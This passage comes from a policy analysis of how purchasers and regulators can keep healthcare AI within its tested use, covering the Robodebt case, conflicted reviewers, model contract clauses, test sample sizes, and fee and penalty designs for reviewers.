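Critics of regulation rightly point out that each of these rules also has a cost. If radiologists misread 5% of scans and software misread 3%, a law requiring a radiologist's reading would cost society $436 a scan, on the figures used earlier. Nobody would sue over the extra errors or connect them with the law.

Critics of the FDA's earlier guidance on advisory software, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, made this kind of complaint. They said the guidance held back useful products by imposing conditions that Congress hadn't written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA's commissioner said the January revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH)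 Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency made such large changes without asking for public comment.

Rules can also protect established companies. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that the growing regulatory requirements over an AI device's lifetime create barriers to entry and concentrate the market. A large company with a regulatory department may outcompete a small one whose product is more accurate.

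The bluntest rules apply however well the AI performs. Colorado's new law bars insurers from covering psychotherapy conducted by an AI system, even when the wait for a human therapist is long. In Texas, AI can't make a denial even if it is proven to refuse necessary care less often than the insurer's doctors do. Such bans are easy to enforce because an inspector only has to establish whether the AI did the job, not how carefully a person checked it. I think that ease of enforcement justifies a ban on AI denials, where the insurer profits from mistakes and a doctor can do the work instead, but not a ban on AI therapy if the patient would otherwise get none.

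A rule that confined American clinics to authorised uses would have a similar drawback. It would stop them from giving the AI eye exam to young people with diabetes. In the trial, far more of these patients had their eyes examined when they were offered the AI exam than when they were referred to a specialist.

Washington's law handles the problem more neatly by letting algorithms approve requests without a human and applying its requirements only to denials. Insurers already have a reason to look for mistaken approvals, which cost them money, but they have no such reason to look for mistaken denials.

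### Robodebt

The best-documented case of a purchaser ignoring a rule to save money comes from outside medicine. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The system was simple automation rather than AI, and its central step was a division that anyone could do by hand. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023.

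Australian welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had income figures only for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, would correctly report no income while on benefits. The averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, so she would appear to have been overpaid throughout.

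Staff had previously treated tax data as a reason to investigate, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under the new system, the person had to disprove the debt herself, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If she didn't respond, the system used the average. Removing the staff work let the government increase these reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the peak. Ministers had adopted the plan as a budget measure expected to save more than A$1 billion.

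The law already forbade this. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy advised that averaging didn't fit the legislation. The proposal to the cabinet left out that advice and said no change in the law was needed. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, which kept the question away from the higher courts, and that level of the tribunal didn't publish its decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, also investigated in 2017, but the royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft.

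The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case that legal aid lawyers had brought for one of the people affected. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government has since repaid the money it collected and agreed to further compensation, so the scheme cost far more than it saved.

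Robodebt's error was obvious once somebody looked, but people still took about five years from the first legal warning to stop the scheme. It would be much harder to spot that a neural network was wrongly refusing 3% of claims instead of 2%. Robodebt would also probably fall outside the EU's AI Act today, even though a buyer can save just as much by replacing staff with a bad formula as with AI. The Act's definition of AI leaves out systems that only carry out rules written by people.

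### Who checks without profiting

The Australian tribunal members gained nothing from the savings, and they got the law right more than two years before the government conceded. Their rulings helped the individuals who appealed but didn't stop the scheme, because the government, which had lost those cases, controlled what happened next. Besides being neutral, a checker needs to see more than the cases people happen to bring, and needs the power to make its rulings apply to other cases.

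Most of the rules on insurers' AI depend on people who are not neutral. The clinician who must approve a denial works for the insurer or its contractor, as in WISeR. The insurer reviews the accuracy of its own software, and a federal agency tests the system meant to reduce the agency's own spending. These people may be conscientious, but a buyer who wants to save money chooses them, sets their workload and decides what happens to their findings.

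FDA reviewers, judges, inspectors general and state insurance examiners don't gain when a buyer cuts costs. The FDA reviews a product before sale but not how a hospital then uses it, and it doesn't review insurers' software at all. Courts review only the few cases that reach them, years later. The Inspector General's doctors could choose which files to open, so they could find wrong denials that nobody had appealed, but they last published such a review in 2022.

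Washington's independent medical reviewers come closest to having all three. The state assigns them by rotation, so an insurer can't pick a friendly one, and they must have no conflict of interest. The insurer pays their fee and must carry out their decision. They can override the insurer's definition of medical necessity if it is unreasonable, and report a pattern of bad conduct to the insurance commissioner. If the insurer is ending care already under way, the patient can ask for it to continue until the reviewers decide, though she may have to pay for it if she loses. But reviewers see a case only after the patient has been through the insurer's own appeal process or the insurer has missed its deadlines, and most patients never appeal.

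## What purchase terms would keep AI within its tested use?

A purchaser can write conditions into the contract before it uses the software on patients, whereas appeals and outside reviews begin only after someone has refused care or misread a scan. Eight terms would provide most of the protection against untested use, though each has a drawback and can fail.

| Term | Cost to the purchaser | Weakness |
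|---|---|---|
| Written scope of use (task, patients, setting, supervision) | Every new use needs a new agreement | Vendor and purchaser may both gain by ignoring it |
| Local test before launch | Delayed savings | Staff may take more care during the test than afterwards |
| Staged start, with a pass mark for each stage | Paying for the software and the professional at once | A manager short of money can lower the mark |
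| Same payment for an approval and a denial | Paying for reviews that save nothing | The reviewer has little reason to look hard at either |
| Random audit of approvals and denials | Independent clinicians' time | Auditors make mistakes too |
| Stop conditions | Occasional false alarms | Useless if nobody else can do the work |
| Published error and overturn rates | Bad publicity, and vendors who refuse to sell | An insurer can lower its overturn rate by rejecting more appeals |
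| Funded human fallback | Staff the purchaser hoped to do without | Their skills may fade |

A buyer that bears a tenth of the harm has little reason to ask for these terms. They are more likely to come from a purchaser that is accountable for the results, such as a government agency, or from a payer that makes them a condition of payment.

### What the model contracts say

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, whose members include hospitals, insurers and device makers, offers 17 sample clauses for hospitals and other buyers of AI in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The scope clause limits the software to a named use in named departments and treats a pilot separately from full use. But the sample wording lets the vendor approve the move from pilot to full use, and a vendor that charges by the scan earns more if it approves. A hospital would do better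 to give that decision to someone on its own staff whose budget doesn't benefit from the move.

Another clause gives the hospital some reason to stay within the agreed scope, because going outside it would leave the hospital bearing more of the cost if a patient sued. The vendor covers claims arising from the software's output only if the hospital used it properly, and the hospital covers the vendor for claims caused by misuse.

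The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) put more of the burden on the supplier. The public buyer describes the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The supplier must test the system against accuracy thresholds chosen in advance, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The supplier must also consider foreseeable misuse, which for stroke software would presumably include doctors treating the lack of an alert as a diagnosis. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission says they aren't its official position.

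Both documents cover updates. The council's wording requires 30 days' notice and a trial in a test environment, and lets the hospital reject an update or go back to the old version. These terms would have mattered to a clinic using the Swedish trial's mammography software, whose later version changes which women get a second reader. But a vendor may be unwilling to maintain an old version for one customer, so refusing an update could mean losing support.

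The council's sample clauses are weakest on compensation. They guarantee a minimum accuracy but offer a refund only for downtime. With the sample figures, about seven extra hours offline in a month would earn the hospital a 50% credit. The guide also warns against capping damages inappropriately when AI harms patients, yet its sample cap covers such harm unless the vendor was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. And it lists "performance benchmarks" as confidential, so a hospital that found a high error rate might not be free to warn others. A purchaser using these clauses would need to change all three terms.

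### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital tries scan-reading software on 150 cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of 150 correct readings in a row would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 2%.

However, a perfect score is a poor pass mark. Software that errs in 1% of cases would make at least one mistake in 150 cases about 78% of the time. A hospital that required a perfect score would reject most systems that were twice as accurate as its radiologists.

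Comparing the software with the radiologist takes far more cases. To have an 80% chance of telling a 3% error rate from a 2% one (80% *power*), with the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, the hospital needs about 3,800 cases in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

Telling 4% from 2% takes only about 1,100 in each group, because the number needed falls quickly as the gap widens.

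If the software and the radiologist read the same scans, 3,800 scans are enough in total. Fewer are needed if both tend to misread the same difficult scans. About 2,400 are enough if the software also misreads half of the scans the radiologist misreads.

All of these figures cover errors across every scan. To measure how much disease the software misses, the hospital can use only results from patients who have the disease. At 2% prevalence, it would have to test 7,500 people to find 150 patients with the disease.

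### Why small buyers need to share

A clinic that reads 2,000 scans a year would need almost two years to collect 3,800, but twenty such clinics together could collect that many in five weeks.

As in the silent trial described earlier, the delay costs more than the test. Running the software on 3,800 scans costs $15,200. An independent expert needs to read only the 190 or so scans on which the software and the radiologist disagree, since the others don't affect the difference between them. At $40 each, those readings add $7,600. The clinic gives up about $137,000 in savings while it waits. If twenty clinics shared that loss, each would bear less than $7,000.

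A pooled result can hide poor accuracy at one clinic with a bad camera or unusual patients, so each clinic still needs a small test. Checking 150 scans would expose an error rate of 10%, which would produce about 15 mistakes rather than the three expected at 2%, but it couldn't distinguish 2% from 3%.

Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 82% said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79% said they had evaluated or monitored models after launch, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The share that reported checking all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year. These figures don't show how thorough the tests were, since a test of 20 cases would count the same as a test of 4,000.

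The gaps in local testing fit what one would expect if money were the reason. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local testing, as were hospitals with low operating margins in 2023 data, according to Healthcare Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals also tested billing software less often than software that predicts risks for inpatients. Billing was the fastest-growing use in the survey by Chang and colleagues, rising from 36% to 61% of hospitals with predictive AI.

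*AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) to New York health centres, lists the centres' difficulties as stretched compliance teams, little data infrastructure and weak bargaining power with vendors. It suggests that they share services with peers, and points them to contract addenda from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente. A small clinic can copy Kaiser's wording, but a vendor that would accept those terms to win Kaiser's business may not accept them from the clinic. Buying as a group would give clinics more bargaining power as well as a larger sample.

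CHAI also recommends that a health centre start in stages, first running the software silently, then piloting it on a small scale, then extending it. The stages protect patients only if the contract sets a result the software must reach before the next stage begins. Utah set such a requirement for Legion Health but not for Doctronic.

An *assurance laboratory* would go further by testing products independently for many buyers. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) proposes something similar, in which hospitals in the association's quality programmes would help develop and test ways of using AI responsibly. There seems to be no published evidence yet that a shared laboratory has changed what hospitals buy.

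Certification is further along, but it covers only how a hospital governs and monitors its AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate in June 2026 for organisations that use AI responsibly. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced the next month that it was the first health system to earn one. The certificate "does not validate or certify individual products", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, so a certified hospital could still buy an inaccurate system, though it should be more likely to notice the problem.

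Earlier guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI told health systems to ask vendors how they validated a product and whether they could validate it locally. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that the guidance also allows a hospital to contract out the monitoring, including to its electronic records supplier. That saves a small hospital money, but 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI got some of it from their records supplier, which would then be monitoring its own product.

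### Paying reviewers the same for yes and no

A company that reviews requests for care can profit from its errors, so testing its software isn't enough. A WISeR company earns up to $225 for denying the $1,000 treatment in the earlier example, and nothing for approving it. If Medicare instead paid $40 per review and each review cost the company $30, the company would earn $10 whether it approved or denied the treatment. But it would then make the most money by reviewing quickly and carelessly, so a fixed fee also needs an audit.

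Medicare's regional contractors historically worked for a fixed annual budget, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). Congress required that *recovery auditors*, companies that search for overpayments in bills Medicare has already paid, instead receive a percentage of what they recover. Critics said this encouraged them to deny too much. Nobody seems to have compared how the two kinds of contractor decide the same claims, so direct evidence that fixed fees produce better reviews is missing.

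The auditors' record is disputed. An article in McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care, defended the percentage fee by citing independent reviewers who had found the auditors 96% accurate. RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings* reports that in 2019 the auditors conducted 168,000 reviews and issued 35,000 denials. Providers appealed almost 20,000 of those denials and at least partly won 56% of the appeals.

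The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The roughly 11,000 successful appeals are 32% of denials but less than 7% of reviews. If the accuracy figure counted every review, including the many in which the auditor found nothing wrong, it could be high even though nearly a third of denials were overturned. A contract that sets an accuracy target should therefore set a separate one for denials.

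### What penalty removes the gain

If an appeal succeeds, CMS takes back its payment to the WISeR company for that denial, but the payment rules add no fine. The American Medical Association's *Payment recovery audit program needs overhaul* criticized the same arrangement for recovery auditors, who only had to return their fee when they lost an appeal, and called for financial penalties for inaccurate findings.

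The size of penalty needed depends on how often somebody catches a wrongful denial. Call that probability d, and let b be what the company earns from a denial that stands. A wrongful denial earns b with probability 1 − d, and with probability d it earns nothing and costs the company the penalty. For the company to lose on average, the penalty must exceed

b × (1 − d) ÷ d

With illustrative values of b = $225 and d = 17%, that is about $1,100. The 17% is the share of nursing-facility refusals that Medicare Advantage plans reversed on appeal, but nobody knows what share of wrongful WISeR denials doctors overturn. The share is probably lower for cheap treatments, which are less worth appealing. The American Medical Association cites a survey in which appealing a recovery audit cost about $110 per claim.

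Random audits raise d because they also catch wrongful denials that nobody contests. If the auditors recognise every wrongful denial they review, the penalty can be much smaller.

| Share of denials audited | Chance of catching a wrongful one | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | $1,100 |
| 10% | 25% | $660 |
| 25% | 38% | $370 |
| 50% | 59% | $160 |

An insurer that keeps the whole saving is much harder to deter. If it wrongly refuses a $16,000 nursing facility stay and pays for no other care instead, with a 17% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $78,000. Auditing half of the refusals would lower that to about $11,000.

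Medicare's recovery auditors face a milder penalty. According to AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, one of them, Performant, earns a fee of 8.1% of the money at stake if 9% of its findings are overturned, and the fee rises by a tenth of a percentage point for each point the overturn rate falls. If the rate exceeds 10%, Medicare can cut the number of records the company may request, or end its contract. If the overturn rate counts all denials, an auditor with a 5% rate gains about $90 from one more wrongful $1,000 denial that stands, and loses about $90 from one that is overturned. Wrongful denials are therefore still profitable unless about half of them are overturned, leaving aside the risk of losing the contract.

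Medicare also does not pay recovery auditors until the second level of appeal is over, according to the Federation of American Hospitals' *Medicare Recovery Audit Contractor Program*. Under WISeR, by contrast, CMS may advance a company half of its projected payment before doctors' time to resubmit runs out. Delaying payment makes penalties easier to collect, though a small company may struggle to pay its staff in the meantime.

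A penalty also has to apply to wrongful approvals. Otherwise a company on a fixed fee could avoid all risk by approving everything without review, and Medicare would still pay it. The formula assumes that the company has enough assets to pay.

### Audit, stop and fall back

A small audit of denials would be enough. If about 13% are wrong, as in the Inspector General's 2022 study, a random sample of 400 would measure the rate to within about three percentage points. At ten minutes a file and $120 an hour, reading 400 denials and 400 approvals would cost $16,000. The council's sample clause on audits wouldn't clearly allow this, because it mentions facilities, security and data handling but not individual decisions. The purchaser would have to add a right to draw files at random, and have someone other than the vendor choose them.

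Purchase terms can also limit what the human reviewer sees. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a clinician assesses harder requests without an AI summary or an AI recommendation to deny. They accept that this saves less time. An employer hiring a company to run its health plan could require the same promise in the contract. If the promise also appears in the policy that members receive, members may be able to enforce it, as the families suing UnitedHealth are trying to do.

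The purchaser could publish the audit results alongside the overturn rate and the number of appeals. An insurer can improve its overturn rate by rejecting more appeals, but that can't improve the results of an independent audit. Hospitals can ask vendors to post *model cards*, standard summaries of what a system does and how well, in CHAI's public registry.

Stop conditions work best as numbers that everyone agrees on beforehand. Suppose a hospital audits 200 random scans a month from software that is expected to err in 2% of cases, and stops using it if an audit finds nine or more errors. If the error rate stayed at 2%, an audit would reach that limit by chance about once in four years. If the rate rose to 6%, the first month's audit would have about an 85% chance of reaching it. At 3%, the chance would be only 15% each month, so the hospital should also add up the results over the year.

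A hospital can realistically stop using the software only if someone can take over the reading. If the software reads every scan and radiologists also read one in ten, the average cost rises by $4 a scan, leaving $32 of the $36 saving. If those scans are chosen at random and the radiologists read them without seeing the software's answer, they would also supply most of the monthly audit and keep the radiologists in practice. The radiologists couldn't take on all the hospital's scans immediately, so the contract would also need to include an outside reading service for urgent cases.

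### Delay, and the advantage of size

Testing can delay patients' access to a good tool. If the software errs in only 1% of cases, waiting costs society $236 a scan, or about $900,000 over 3,800 scans. A hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year gets through that many in only two weeks, so most of the delay that critics fear falls on small buyers that test alone.

The objection is stronger where patients would otherwise get nothing. Making a clinic without an eye specialist wait two years for a precise error rate would probably do more harm than the software's mistakes. The clinic could start using the software after a small check and keep measuring its error rate, under a contract that limits its use to patients who have no timely alternative.

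Long contracts also favour large vendors. The council's sample clauses require yearly security certification and round-the-clock support, which a company with hundreds of customers can afford but a start-up with a better product may not. The council sorts systems by how much damage they could do, so hospitals can set fewer requirements for a scheduling tool than for software that diagnoses without a doctor. Shared testing also helps newcomers, since a vendor would have to prove its product's accuracy once instead of at fifty hospitals.

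That would give the laboratory a lot of power. If vendors' fees funded it, its largest customers would be the companies with the most to lose from a bad result, so the purchasers should pay for the tests. Its mistakes would also affect every buyer at once, which is another reason for each hospital to keep its own small check.
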